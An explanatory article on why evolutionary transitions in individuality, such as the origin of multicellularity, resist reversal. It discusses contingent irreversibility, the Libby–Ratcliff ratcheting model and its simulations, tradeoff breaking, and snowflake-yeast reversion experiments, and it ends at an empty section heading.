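# Why evolutionary transitions in individuality are hard to reverse: ratchets, entrenchment and dependence

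## What it means to go back after a transition in individuality

An evolutionary transition in individuality is a change in which organisms that once reproduced independently become parts of a new organism that reproduces as a whole. Animals arose this way. The distant ancestors of their cells lived and divided on their own, but a liver cell today divides only inside a body, and its lineage ends when that body dies. Plants, ant and termite colonies, and the complex cells that make up plants and animals arose through similar changes. Reversion is the return of the parts to independent life, and a revertant is an individual that has made that return.

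Biologists know of no animal or land plant whose descendants live as free single cells, though some fungi, cyanobacteria (bacteria that photosynthesise) and green algae did lose multicellularity. Reversion ought to be common, because groups of cells evolve easily. Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, put the number of independent origins of multicellularity at 25 or more. That figure is probably far too low. Ratcliff, Conlin and Herron, in *Conclusion*, trace it to a 2004 analysis and point to newer work that finds at least 25 origins in the green algae alone. Libby, Conlin and colleagues also review experiments in which single-celled species evolved into simple clusters in the laboratory. In budding yeast, the loss of one gene's function was enough. If one mutation can turn single cells into a group, another should be able to turn the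 group back into single cells.

Group life also has disadvantages, which should favour revertants whenever its benefits lapse. Biologists express these disadvantages as a difference in fitness, the rate at which a type leaves descendants. They usually measure fitness relative to a competitor in a stated environment, because a type that does well in one environment can do badly in another. Clustered yeast did well when experimenters selected for cells that sank quickly, but Libby and colleagues cite a fitness disadvantage of about 10% without that selection. For a mat-forming type of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the disadvantage was 20% in conditions where forming a mat brought no benefit.

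A fitness disadvantage of this size compounds quickly. Suppose clustered cells leave nine descendants per generation for every ten that single cells leave. If one single-celled mutant arises among 100,000 clustered cells and chance does not remove it early, its descendants will be as numerous as the clustered cells after about 110 generations. A fast-growing microbe can go through that many generations in days or weeks.

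### Which changes count as transitions

Most later work starts from the list of transitions that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry drew up in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. In many of these transitions, entities that could once replicate independently "can replicate only as part of a larger whole" afterwards, as quoted in *The origin of multicellularity in cyanobacteria*. The book also covered changes in how organisms store and transmit information, such as the origin of language. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* describes a narrower approach that has since become common, which includes only the events that produced a new unit of selection, an entity that natural selection favours or eliminates as a whole.

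There are four standard examples of these transitions. Genes that had copied themselves separately joined into chromosomes, which cells copy as a unit. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, treats this as the last phase in the origin of the first cells. The eukaryotic cell, the type with a nucleus, arose when one microbe began living inside another. Multicellular organisms evolved from single cells. Eusocial insect colonies, in which workers rear the queen's offspring and mostly have none of their own, evolved from solitary insects.

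The evolutionary biologist David Queller called a transition fraternal when relatives unite and egalitarian when unrelated partners do. Multicellular bodies and insect colonies arose through fraternal transitions. Their members started out alike, benefited at first simply from the group's size, and specialised only later. The eukaryotic cell arose through an egalitarian transition, since its partners belonged to different lineages and brought different abilities from the start.

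Going back would involve different things after a fraternal transition than after an egalitarian one. Each cell in a young fraternal group carries the full genome of an ancestor that lived alone, so a single cell could in principle resume that life. In an egalitarian union, no partner ever had all the functions of the whole. Szathmáry gives the example of lichens, which combine a fungus with an alga, and notes that a fungal cell cannot give rise to an algal one. If the partners separate, each has only its own abilities, some of which it may have lost.

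The usual definitions of a transition already require the parts to depend on the whole. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) requires that the former individuals can replicate only as part of the larger unit, and that conflict within the unit is slight enough for it to behave as a single organism. Cellular slime moulds do not qualify, partly because their amoebae can live alone for many generations and gather into a fruiting body only in harsh conditions. They are facultatively multicellular, meaning that they switch according to circumstances, whereas animals are obligately multicellular. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma goes further and dates the origin of a transition to the moment when the parts become irreversibly committed to their role.

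Under either definition, a completed transition cannot be undone, because a group whose members could still leave would not have qualified. These definitions help classify organisms, but they don't explain why groups persist. Groups whose members could leave must have existed first, and some of them lasted long enough to change. A looser definition requires only that the parts have come to reproduce as a new whole, so whether a transition can be reversed has to be determined case by case.

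### Conflict within the group and abandonment of it

A new group can fail in two different ways, conflict and reversion, and biologists have written far more about conflict. Conflict arises when some members increase their own reproduction at the group's expense. In an animal, the result is cancer. A cell lineage picks up mutations that make it divide without restraint, and it spreads through the body and harms it. Biologists call such lineages selfish, a term that refers only to the effect on reproduction.

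Most multicellular organisms begin life as a single cell, and this bottleneck greatly limits conflict. Because all the cells of the new body descend from that one cell, they are genetically identical apart from new mutations. A mutation that makes cells selfish may spread within one body by exploiting normal neighbours. But if it passes through the bottleneck, every cell of the next body carries it and no normal cells are left to exploit. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that conflict remains central to the subject, but accepts that it played no part at the origin of multicellularity. The first groups were clonal, formed by daughter cells that stayed attached after division, and were too small to have accumulated many mutations.

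Larger bodies need more cell divisions, and each division can introduce mutations. Early in development, many animals set aside a germ line, the cells that will become eggs and sperm. Other cell lineages then can't contribute to the next generation, so a selfish mutant among them dies with the body. Bourke also reviews Reeve and Jeanne's hypothesis about why a germ line would evolve. A cell lineage that mutates less than the rest stays genetically closer to the other lineages, on average, than they are to one another. Selection would then favour cells that leave reproduction to that lineage.

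Reversion happens when conditions change so that cells do better alone, and the whole group way of life disappears. It does not require selfish cells. Whether cells do better alone can depend strongly on their surroundings, as in the green alga *Desmodesmus subspicatus*. It forms colonies when it detects chemicals from *Daphnia*, a small crustacean that eats it, and colonies survive attack better. Libby and colleagues report that without the predator, the single-celled form displaces the colonial one. *Desmodesmus* can switch within its normal life, so it loses little when the predator leaves. A lineage whose cells always form groups would need a mutation to produce single cells, and selection would then favor them in the same way.

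A group of cells could be free of internal conflict and still revert easily to single-celled life, because defences against conflict do little to prevent reversion. Suppose the cell that founds the next group carries a mutation that stops its daughter cells from sticking together. It will produce a population of single cells that are closely related and not in conflict with one another. The single-cell bottleneck between generations contains a cancer, but it doesn't stop this mutation. It also gives every generation a single-celled stage from which independent life might resume.

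### Three things "irreversible" can mean

Calling a transition irreversible can mean that revertants never arise. The simplest cause is the loss of a gene that a cell needs to live alone. Another is that going back requires several mutations where it once required one. If a mutation occurs once in a million cell divisions, two such mutations will occur in the same division only once in a million million. The two can still accumulate one at a time, but only if cells with only the first survive long enough to acquire the second. Libby and colleagues use "type 2 ratcheting" for any change that makes revertants arise less often.

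A different claim is that revertants do arise but then die or are outcompeted. A cell that cannot feed itself will die even without competitors, whereas a cell that only grows slowly may thrive alone and fail only where it has faster competitors. A change of environment can rescue the slow-growing cell much more easily.

A mutation that improves performance inside a group can also worsen it outside, through pleiotropy, in which one mutation has several effects. The human sickle-cell mutation is a standard example of pleiotropy because one copy protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious blood disease. Libby and colleagues suggest that in the volvocine green algae, which range from single cells to large spherical colonies, a change in the number of successive cell divisions might benefit a colony but handicap a cell on its own. Type 1 ratcheting is their term for the build-up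 of mutations that help in a group and harm outside it.

Independence can also return in a form unlike the ancestor. This is the sense of going back closest to Dollo's law, which the Belgian palaeontologist Louis Dollo proposed in 1893. Dollo claimed that an organism does not return exactly to a former state, even if it finds itself back in the same conditions, because it "always keeps some trace of the intermediate stages through which it has passed". People often cite the law for the broader claims that evolution cannot reverse or that a lost organ can never reappear. A free-living single cell descended from an animal would be a major reversion, but it would not break Dollo's law if its genome or structure still showed signs of its animal past. The law also gives no reason to think that such a cell could not evolve.

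Exact returns are so unlikely partly because of epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. Jamie Bridgham, Eric Ortlund and Joseph Thornton demonstrated this in 2009 with a hormone receptor, a protein that responds to a chemical signal. Its ancestor could bind two hormones. Two changes to the protein left it able to bind only one, and several later changes made no difference to the binding. When the researchers reversed the original two changes, the old function did not come back, because the later changes had made the ancestral form unstable. Biologists call a change entrenched when later changes have come to depend on it, so that undoing it is harmful or impossible. The later changes in the receptor were harmless when they occurred, so a reversal can become blocked without any selection against it.

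The absence of free-living single cells descended from animals is consistent with several explanations. Perhaps none ever arose, or perhaps many did but starved or lost out to microbes that had been living alone for a billion years. A successful one might also have changed so much that nobody has recognised it. At least in organisms that grow fast enough, researchers can test these possibilities by looking for revertants, growing them by themselves, and then putting them in competition with the group.

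### Contingent irreversibility

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry used the term "contingent irreversibility" for the way parts become unable to leave the whole. In *Selfish rebels in a parliament of genes* (Times Higher Education, 1995), a review of their book, Mark Pagel explained that a part that has been copied only along with the whole for many generations can become unable to reproduce by itself. His example was the mitochondrion, the energy-producing part of the eukaryotic cell. Its ancestors were free-living, but it no longer has what it would need to survive outside the cell. The irreversibility is contingent because it comes from the particular history of the parts, rather than from a general principle that prevents small cells from living on their own.

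Szathmáry later applied the idea to the genetic code, the set of rules by which cells translate genes into proteins. In his scenario, two early cell lineages have codes that overlap only partly, so each can build some amino acids (the units of proteins) into its proteins that the other cannot. When the two codes come together in one cell, neither needs the other at first. But amino acids from both codes gradually enter all the cell's proteins, including the enzymes that carry out translation. The enzymes for each code then contain amino acids that only the other code can supply, so neither code can work alone. Szathmáry concludes that there is "practically no way back". The scenario is a reconstruction, since nobody can observe the origin of the code, but it shows how parts that were once self-sufficient can become dependent on each other.

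West and colleagues treat contingent irreversibility as another name for mutual dependence, the condition in which each part needs functions that only other parts supply. This is persuasive for old, highly integrated organisms but less so for newly evolved ones, because dependence takes time to develop. Partners from different species may already be specialised when they meet, but among relatives, as West and colleagues point out, division of labour should evolve only after groups have formed. A new cluster of identical cells therefore has no specialists to depend on, and every cell in it can probably still live alone. If conditions changed so that clustered cells were 10% less fit than solitary ones, the descendants of one revertant among 100,000 clustered cells could make up almost the whole population within about 200 generations, probably long before the cells had lost anything they would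 need to live alone. Something else must therefore have held the first groups together through such periods, before mutual dependence developed.

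## The Libby–Ratcliff model of ratcheting

In *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* (*Science*, 2014), Eric Libby and William Ratcliff proposed that cells in groups acquire traits that entrench them in group life. These traits might hold a young group together before its cells come to depend on one another, giving it time to evolve greater complexity. The traits need not have anything to do with sticking together, as long as they help a cell in a group and harm a cell that lives alone. The title compares this process to a ratchet, a device that allows movement in only one direction.

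The article started from conflict within bacterial mats, where cells that stop making the mat's glue save resources and often escape when the mat collapses. The Santa Fe Institute, where Libby worked, quotes Libby and Ratcliff as concluding that the key problem is "how multicellularity persists when the balance of selection tilts toward single cells". Their main candidate for a ratchet was programmed cell death, which is fatal to a solitary cell but can help a large cluster of yeast break into smaller ones. In NASA's *How Did Multicellular Life Evolve?* (2017), Libby added two other candidates, division of labour between cells and the way symbionts lose genes they would need outside their hosts.

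These candidates differ greatly in strength. A slightly higher death rate only handicaps a solitary cell, whereas losing an essential function may kill it. Ratcliff said in Georgia Tech's *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* (2014) that once groups have evolved traits that harm single cells, "the path back to unicellularity is cut off". The mathematical model that he and Libby published two years later with Peter Conlin and Ben Kerr supports a more limited claim. In the model, such traits usually delay the return to single-celled life, and they prevent it only when their combined harm is enough to cancel the whole advantage of living alone.

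### Two kinds of cell in a changing environment

The 2016 model has two types of cell, G cells that live in groups and I cells that live independently. Libby and colleagues expressed every advantage or disadvantage of group life through the fitness of the G cells, without tracking which G cells belong to which group. The environment switches between a state that favours groups and one that favours single cells. At the start, the type that suits the current state has a fitness of 1 and the other has a fitness of 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.1, the ill-suited type reproduces at 90% of the other's rate.

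Each round begins with 100 cells and ends when there are 100,000, after about ten doublings. Cells reproduce one at a time, and a cell's chance of being next is proportional to its fitness. For example, with one I cell of fitness 1 and two G cells of fitness 0.9, the I cell has a 36% chance of reproducing next, compared with 33% if all three were equally fit. At the end of the round, 100 randomly chosen cells start the next round. This is a bottleneck in population size, unrelated to the single-cell stage in an animal's life cycle.

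A cell can switch type when it reproduces. It also has a one in 1,000 chance of acquiring a beneficial mutation, so a full round produces about 100 beneficial mutations. Most disappear at the bottleneck. A mutant that arises during the last doubling has one or two descendants among the 100,000 cells, and the chance that any of them will help found the next round is one or two in 1,000.

The size of each benefit comes from an exponential distribution with a rate of 35, a value that Libby and colleagues took from work by Gerrish and Lenski on competing mutations. Most benefits are small. The average is 1/35, or about 0.029, and only about one mutation in 33 has a benefit above 0.1.

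### Type 1: revertants that compete badly

Suppose that G cells have accumulated mutations with a total benefit of *s*, so their fitness where groups do well is 1 + *s*. Libby and colleagues assumed that a fifth of this benefit carries over to the environment that favours single cells, so the fitness of G cells there is 1 − *c* + 0.2*s*.

For comparison, they ran some simulations in which these mutations had no effect on a cell that left the group. A revertant then has a fitness of 1, and its advantage over G cells is *c* − 0.2*s*. With ratcheting, the mutations that helped the G cell by *s* lower the revertant's fitness by the same amount, to 1 − *s*, which reduces its advantage to *c* − 1.2*s*.

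When *c* is 0.1, the revertant's advantage vanishes at *s* = 0.083 with ratcheting and at *s* = 0.5 without it. Reaching these values takes about three and about seventeen mutations of average size, respectively, assuming that their effects add up. If each new mutation helped less than the last, as often happens in laboratory populations, both numbers would be higher. Selection would lower them, because mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread.

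Ratcheting can protect groups even while revertants still have an advantage. The table below shows how many generations the descendants of one revertant among 100,000 cells would need to make up 99% of the population when *c* is 0.1. It leaves out chance, bottlenecks and further mutations.

| Average-sized mutations in G cells | Revertant's advantage with ratcheting | Generations to 99% | Revertant's advantage without ratcheting | Generations to 99% |
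|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 153 | 0.100 | 153 |
| 1 | 0.066 | 230 | 0.094 | 163 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 475 | 0.089 | 174 |
| 3 | −0.003 | never | 0.083 | 186 |

Two mutations roughly triple the time that groups can survive unfavourable conditions, which may be long enough for the environment to favour them again. The mutations also make groups more dominant in the environment that suits them, where the advantage of G cells over I cells is *c* + 2*s* with ratcheting and *c* + *s* without it. Fewer single cells therefore remain when the environment changes.

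Libby and colleagues tested the effect by growing simulated populations in the group-favouring environment for different lengths of time. They then switched the environment and counted the rounds until I cells made up 99% of the population, running 100 simulations for each length of time. Without ratcheting, earlier growth in groups had only a small effect, which came from clearing out I cells that were already present. With ratcheting, populations that had spent longer as groups took longer to revert, although a very short period was not enough. The results varied widely depending on which mutations happened to spread, and in some simulations groups lasted three to five times as long as the median.

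In other simulations, mutations accumulated until I cells were less fit than G cells even in the environment that originally favoured single cells. Revertants still appeared, but they no longer had any advantage. In some of these runs, G cells lasted until the simulation ended after 300 rounds, or roughly 3,000 doublings.

When Libby and colleagues raised *c* from 0.1 to 0.5, populations with and without ratcheting no longer behaved differently over the same periods and at the same population size. This is expected because eliminating an advantage of 0.5 takes about fifteen average-sized mutations, and the first three reduce it only to about 0.4. Revertants with such a large advantage also spread very quickly. A single revertant among 100,000 cells would need about 23 generations to reach 99% of the population, and three ratcheting mutations would extend this only to about 28.

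Type 1 ratcheting is therefore most effective where group life reduces fitness only slightly. Clustering reduces fitness in yeast by about 10%, which is small enough that a few mutations could matter. For mats of *Pseudomonas*, where the reduction is 20%, the same calculation gives about six mutations of average size.

The ratchet in the model can work in either direction. An I cell that adapts to solitary life loses as much fitness by later switching to group life as a group-adapted cell loses by switching to solitary life. A long period that favours single cells would therefore entrench them as single cells, and the outcome depends on which environment lasts longer.

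### Type 2: revertants that arise less often

Type 1 ratcheting affects how well revertants compete, while Type 2 ratcheting makes them arise less often. The loss of a gene could cause Type 2 ratcheting by accident, but Libby and colleagues asked whether natural selection would also directly favour less frequent switching.

They used a simpler model of an environment that favours groups. At each time step, every G cell produces one new cell, which is an I cell with probability *p* and otherwise a G cell. I cells reproduce more slowly because of the cost *c*, and they never switch back. The numbers at the next step are:

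G at the next step = (2 − *p*) × G

I at the next step = (2 − *c*) × I + *p* × G

Conlin (2018), in *Microbial evolution in changing environments*, his doctoral dissertation, also gives the solution for any number of steps. A population that starts with only G cells grows after *t* steps by a factor of

[*p*(2 − *c*)^*t* − *c*(2 − *p*)^*t*] / (*p* − *c*).

Whenever I cells are at a disadvantage, this factor is largest when *p* is zero, because every I cell takes the place of a G cell that would have left more descendants.

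The effect is clearest in the extreme case where *c* is 2 and I cells disappear after one step without reproducing. The growth factor then simplifies to 2(2 − *p*)^(*t* − 1). After ten steps, a population with *p* = 0.1 reaches 63% of the size it would have reached without switching, and one with *p* = 0.001 reaches 99.6%. Selection is much weaker when I cells do almost as well as G cells. With *c* = 0.1, the corresponding figures are 91% and 99.9%.

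In the full simulation, populations that started with a switching probability of 0.1 evolved one close to 0.001, whether the cost was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9. Even slower switching would have been slightly better, but the remaining benefit was too small to have much effect in populations of this size.

A starting probability of 0.1 is more suitable for an organism with a built-in switch between two forms than for one that reverts by mutation. If a revertant arises only once in a million cell divisions, ending reversion would increase the population after ten steps by about five parts in a million, even in the extreme case where all I cells disappear. Selection could hardly act on so small a difference. Where reversion needs a mutation, type 2 ratcheting would more plausibly arise as a side effect of other changes, a possibility that Libby and colleagues also raise.

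### How the two types reinforce each other

The two types of ratcheting work best under opposite conditions. Type 1 mutations can easily overcome a small fitness difference between G and I cells, but such a difference selects only weakly for reduced switching. The reverse is true of a large difference. Libby and colleagues therefore expect one type to predominate in any single environment, but they found that each can create conditions that favour the other.

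In one version of the model, the environment alternates every ten generations, and whichever cell type is ill-suited to it incurs a penalty of 0.1. The population grows fastest when cells switch type with a probability of about 0.2. Frequent switching ensures that some cells of the right type are always present when conditions change, so selection in this environment works against type 2 ratcheting.

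A type 1 mutation can reverse this. If the cost to G cells in the unfavourable environment falls to 0.07 while the cost to I cells stays at 0.1, the best switching probability drops below one in a million. Over a full twenty-generation cycle, a lineage that stayed in the G form would end up about 17% larger than one that stayed in the I form, so cells that leave the G form now give up the better long-term option. By the formula *c* − 1.2*s*, a single mutation of slightly below-average size would be enough.

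Slower switching can in turn help type 1 ratcheting, because more of the population consists of G cells in which useful mutations can occur. Libby and colleagues calculated the chance that at least one mutation will have a benefit of *c* or more, enough to close the whole fitness gap at once. If G cells reproduce *n* times and the probability of a beneficial mutation is *m*, the chance is

1 − (1 − e^(−35*c*))^(*nm*).

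Conlin's dissertation omits the minus sign in the formula's exponent. The sign is necessary because e^(−35*c*) is the probability that a benefit exceeds *c*, and without the sign that term would be greater than 1.

Libby and colleagues found that slower switching improved the chance by a factor of 2.4 for a gap of 0.5 and by a factor of 3 for a gap of 0.75. These factors are relative to the worst case, in which every new cell is the opposite type from its parent. Starting from a switching probability of 0.1 would give a much smaller improvement. With a gap of 0.5, about 82% of the population would already be G cells, so eliminating switching could improve the chance by a factor of only about 1.2.

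A round of the simulation produces about 100 beneficial mutations, and only one in 40 million would be large enough to close a gap of 0.5, so such a mutation would arise about once in 400,000 rounds. Making it 2.4 times as likely would shorten the wait only to about 170,000 rounds. Smaller mutations could close the gap together, but the calculation doesn't include them. The model better supports the effect in the other direction, where a single ordinary mutation can turn selection against switching.

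### What the model assumes

In the simulations with ratcheting, every mutation that helps G cells harms I cells by an equal amount. This assumption guarantees that groups become more stable, and the simulations estimate how quickly that happens. Real mutations are likely to be more varied. If only one in five carried the full penalty for solitary cells and the rest had no effect on them, a revertant's advantage would shrink by an average of 0.4*s* per mutation instead of 1.2*s*. Eliminating an advantage of 0.1 would then take about nine average-sized mutations instead of three. Some mutations might even help solitary cells more than grouped ones, which would make reversion easier.

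Libby and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show how common ratcheting mutations are. They suggest adding or removing a candidate trait in both grouped and single cells, then competing cells that have the trait against cells that don't. A ratcheting trait should improve fitness in groups and reduce it outside them. This would separate the effect of the trait from the general disadvantage of forming groups, which a simple competition between clusters and single cells would not do.

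The model also leaves out harmful mutations, which could make reversion harder. A gene that matters only to solitary cells could break down in a group without reducing the group's fitness. Because such mutations need not benefit the group, a lineage could lose its ability to live alone even if true ratcheting mutations were rare. But these losses would depend on chance and could take much longer to spread than mutations that selection favours.

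The model can't show whether a revertant would survive by itself, because fitness is always relative and the population grows back to 100,000 cells in every round, however badly its members reproduce. A revertant with a fitness of 0.9 would lose to G cells with a fitness of 0.95, but it could fill an empty habitat and adapt there. Libby and colleagues modelled only revertants that compete with groups for the same resources, and type 1 ratcheting protects groups against these. It protects them much less against revertants that find somewhere else to live, unless the revertants have lost something essential.

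Leaving out groups also matters, because the benefits of living together often depend on how cells are arranged. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell, and much of the sugar this releases drifts away before they can absorb it. Libby and colleagues note that at low density, cells in a cluster can capture enough of each other's sugar to grow, whereas a solitary cell cannot. A single fitness value for all G cells can't represent such effects, or how the group reproduces, which determines whether selection ever acts on the cost of a ratcheting mutation.

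Ratcliff, Herron and colleagues (2017), in *Nascent life cycles and the emergence of higher-level individuality*, took up this last problem. They modelled the spread of mutations through three simple life cycles:

- In the aggregative cycle, single cells multiply, clump together at random and later separate.
- In the alternating clonal cycle, each group grows from one cell and then releases single cells.
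- In the strictly multicellular cycle, chains of cells break into shorter chains, and no cell lives alone.

Each mutation could affect both cell reproduction and group success. A ratcheting mutation harms cells but helps groups. Conlin, whose dissertation includes this work, reports that such mutations spread fastest in the strictly multicellular cycle and did not spread in the aggregative one. In the alternating cycle, they spread only when the benefit to groups exceeded the harm to cells.

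Suppose that a mutation reduces cell reproduction by 5% and increases group success by 10%. In the alternating cycle, the ratio of mutants to other cells rises by about 4.5% per cycle (0.95 × 1.10 ≈ 1.045). In the aggregative cycle, mutants share the group benefit with any other cells that join them. In random groups of five, only a fifth of the benefit, or about 2%, gives mutants an advantage over other cells, which is less than the 5% loss in reproduction.

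Chains avoid most of this disadvantage because mutant and normal cells compete directly only inside mixed chains. After a few rounds of breakage, most mutants are in all-mutant chains. The main version of the model especially favors mutants because all chains reach the same size before breaking at the same moment, so slow growth does not delay reproduction. Ratcliff and colleagues also tried a version in which each chain breaks whenever it reaches full size. Ratcheting mutations could still take over, although the comparison with the other life cycles is less direct.

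Ratcheting should therefore progress fastest in lineages that have already dropped the solitary stage. Dropping it can be easy: in budding yeast, a change to one gene is enough, because it makes the cells form clusters that reproduce by breaking apart. Reversion still requires only a mutation at that point, so this does not assume the commitment that ratcheting is supposed to explain. Ratcheting mutations can start to accumulate before the reversion occurs.

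### Ratcheting as "tradeoff breaking"

In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) included ratcheting in a broader account of transitions. They criticised the idea that cells transfer fitness to the group during a transition, so that the group's fitness rises while theirs falls. They proved that cell and group fitness cannot diverge when measured over the same period and under the same conditions, provided that the mix of group sizes is stable. If the number of groups doubles every month and their average size stays the same, the number of cells must also double every month.

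Type 1 ratcheting lowers the fitness that cells would have if they lived alone, which biologists call counterfactual fitness. Bourrat and colleagues accept that measuring it can be useful, but they recommend focusing on traits and the tradeoffs between them.

A tradeoff prevents an organism from doing two things well at once. In cyanobacteria, photosynthesis produces oxygen, which disables the enzyme that captures nitrogen from the air. Some single-celled species get around this by photosynthesising during the day and capturing nitrogen at night, while some multicellular species do both at the same time in different cells. Bourrat and colleagues call this kind of escape tradeoff breaking and propose it as a sign that a transition is under way.

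They apply the idea to ratcheting by treating the alternating environment as the source of a tradeoff, since a population can't be perfectly suited to both of the environment's states. They take the equation that Libby and colleagues used for alternating environments and let both the switching probability and the difference in costs evolve. They assume that mutations affecting switching are much more common than type 1 mutations.

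The switching probability started at one in 100,000 and first rose to about 0.2. Switching became rare again only after type 1 mutations had slowly accumulated and made the G form better in the long term. Where conditions change often, young groups might therefore become more likely to revert at first, and type 2 ratcheting might start only once type 1 is well advanced. Libby and colleagues had shown that type 1 ratcheting can favour type 2, but not that switching might rise first. This order depends on how common the two kinds of mutation are, which nobody has measured for a real transition.

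Whether type 1 ratcheting breaks a tradeoff is less clear. A cyanobacterium with specialised cells performs both functions better, whereas a ratcheting mutation raises a cell's fitness in a group but lowers its fitness alone. In the simulation by Bourrat and colleagues, counterfactual fitness rises as type 1 mutations accumulate. This supports their interpretation less than it seems to, because their equation fixes the fitness of I cells at 1 in the environment that favours them, so a smaller gap between the types can appear only as an improvement in G cells. In the original model, five-sixths of the narrowing comes from harm to the revertant, so the fitness of solitary cells would fall.

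Ratcliff raised a related objection as the *eLife* editor who handled the paper by Bourrat and colleagues. In the published reviews, he asked why they accepted ratcheting but rejected an approach based on counterfactual fitness, when both rest on the same tradeoffs. He and the reviewers also argued that tradeoff breaking is neither necessary nor sufficient for a transition. For example, a herd of zebras might overcome a tradeoff by foraging together without becoming a new individual. In the published article, Bourrat and colleagues accept that tradeoff breaking also occurs outside transitions, and treat it as evidence only where groups already form and persist.

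A reviewer, Corina Tarnita, thought that the hardest time for groups might come earlier, before the rare mutations that break tradeoffs have appeared. The article's main model does not cover this period because it leaves out competition between groups and single cells. The 2016 model includes that competition and predicts that a few ordinary mutations could be enough to protect groups when group life has only a small disadvantage.

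## Snowflake yeast: multicellularity gained and lost in the laboratory

Researchers can test this prediction with snowflake yeast, a clustered form of baker's yeast (*Saccharomyces cerevisiae*) that evolves from single cells within weeks. Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (*Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, 2012) started ten liquid cultures from one single-celled strain. Each day they let the cultures settle and moved only the yeast that reached the bottom first to fresh medium. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days they had displaced the single cells in all ten populations.

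Snowflake yeast form clusters because daughter cells fail to separate from their mothers. A new yeast cell grows as a bud on an existing cell, and enzymes normally digest the wall between them. The gene ACE2 encodes a protein that switches on several of these enzymes. Day and colleagues (2022) explain in *Cellular organization in lab-evolved and extant multicellular species obeys a maximum entropy law* that a single mutation in ACE2 can leave each daughter attached where it budded. The daughter's own daughters also stay attached, so the cluster grows into a branching tree of closely related cells. Clumping yeasts, by contrast, form groups when separate cells stick together.

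Each cell in the tree connects only to its mother and its daughters, so breaking any one link splits the cluster in two. As a cluster grows, its cells press against one another until a link snaps. The smaller piece, or propagule, then grows until it breaks too. Clusters can therefore reproduce without a single-celled stage, and ratcheting should progress fastest in life cycles of this kind.

### Reversion on plates and in liquid

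Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano (2018), in *The Cost of Being Big*, studied what happens to the clusters without selection for fast settling. They took five clustered strains, each from a different one of the ten original populations, and let each compete with its single-celled ancestor for three days in constantly shaken liquid or on agar plates. Clusters had a disadvantage of about 10% in liquid and about 20% on plates.

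They then grew the clustered strains without the ancestor for 30 days, with three populations of each strain in each environment. Every day they washed the yeast off the plates and spread one part in 200 on new plates. They also diluted the liquid cultures 200-fold each day, with no settling step. A population must double between seven and eight times to recover from such a dilution, so the experiment lasted about 230 generations.

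On the plates, single cells were the majority in most populations after 4 days and dominated most populations by day 17. Some of the early single cells may not have been revertants, because clusters also shed pieces of one to three cells that later grew into clusters. These pieces made up 10–30% of the starting cultures. The single cells that Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano isolated after 17 days did not grow into clusters, which shows that their single-celled form was heritable.

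The liquid populations changed little in the first two weeks, and most were still multicellular on day 30. Their clusters gradually became smaller, but single cells remained rare. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano cite an unpublished observation by Ratcliff that clusters still predominated after 160 days in similar conditions.

If clusters had grown 10% more slowly than single cells throughout, the ratio of single cells to clusters would have risen about 1.7-fold a day, given about 7.6 doublings a day. The descendants of a revertant that started as one in 100,000 would have matched the clusters in number after about 22 days and made up almost 99% of the population by day 30. That did not happen, so either revertants arose much later or their advantage shrank before they could spread.

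The advantage of single cells over clusters probably did decline, because it depends on the size of the clusters. In liquid, the cells in the middle of a large cluster receive little food or have no room to divide. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano found that one clustered strain had a maximum growth rate about 10% below that of its ancestor, and needed twice the concentration of food to reach half its own maximum. A smaller cluster has fewer of these inner cells, and if it is small enough, all its cells can grow as fast as they would alone. Clusters in liquid could therefore escape most of their disadvantage by getting smaller, without becoming single cells. The ratcheting model leaves out this possibility.

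The result on agar plates is more puzzling. Clusters were at twice the disadvantage there that they had in liquid, even though the two forms grew at almost the same rate on plates. Single cells cannot move away from their relatives on agar, so they soon become as crowded as the cells in a cluster.

Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano explained this with a simulation of a plate divided into small patches of food. They started with 25,000 cells of each form, with the same growth rate for both. An average cluster contained 146 cells, so the clustered cells began in only about 170 places, while the single cells were scattered across the whole plate. A cluster could quickly take over the food in its own patch, but its cells then competed mainly with one another. Cells spread into neighbouring patches only after the food in their own ran out. The single cells had more food per cell from the start, and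 each daily transfer scattered them again.

The simulated disadvantage was close to the measured one. It increased with cluster size and decreased when cells could spread to new patches sooner, or when the plate was so crowded that single cells had to share patches too. In shaken liquid, mixing constantly brings new food to every cluster, so this local competition is much weaker. The simulation simplifies how nutrients move through agar, but it accounts for a difference that growth rates alone cannot explain.

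Very small clusters lasted for more than 30 days even on plates. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano estimated that single cells would need about 240 generations to displace them, even if single cells started as half the population. Apart from these small clusters, reversion on plates was fast and complete. Single-celled forms arose in every population, survived without difficulty and outcompeted large clusters. Any ratcheting mutations the strains had acquired in 60 days of settling selection were too few or too weak to prevent this.

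### What the revertants kept from their past

Some of these revertants could become multicellular again. *Historical effects during experimental evolution of multicellularity in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, a 2025 article in the journal *Evolution*, describes two ways this happened. One was selfing, in which a yeast cell with two copies of each chromosome produces spores with one copy each, and these spores mate with each other. The offspring combined the parent's genes in new ways and sometimes formed clusters. The other was renewed selection for fast settling, under which the same single-celled genotypes quickly evolved clusters.

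Selfing only rearranges genes already present, so these revertants must still have carried genetic variants that cause clustering. One copy of ACE2 may have regained its function while the other remained defective. If one working copy is enough to separate cells, such a yeast would live as single cells, but about a quarter of its selfed offspring would inherit two defective copies and form clusters. A mutation in a different gene may instead have counteracted the original one.

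The arrangement of cells in the new clusters also differed between some populations. A lineage that went from single cells to clusters, back to single cells and then to clusters again did not necessarily return to its original cluster form. The article attributes such differences to the earliest adaptive changes in each lineage, which still had effects hundreds of generations later.

These traces of the past fit Dollo's law, but they are the opposite of a ratchet because they made it easier to return to group life and did not stop the yeast from living as single cells. In alternating conditions, such a lineage could switch between the two forms more readily than one that had never been multicellular.

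### Increased cell death as a candidate ratchet

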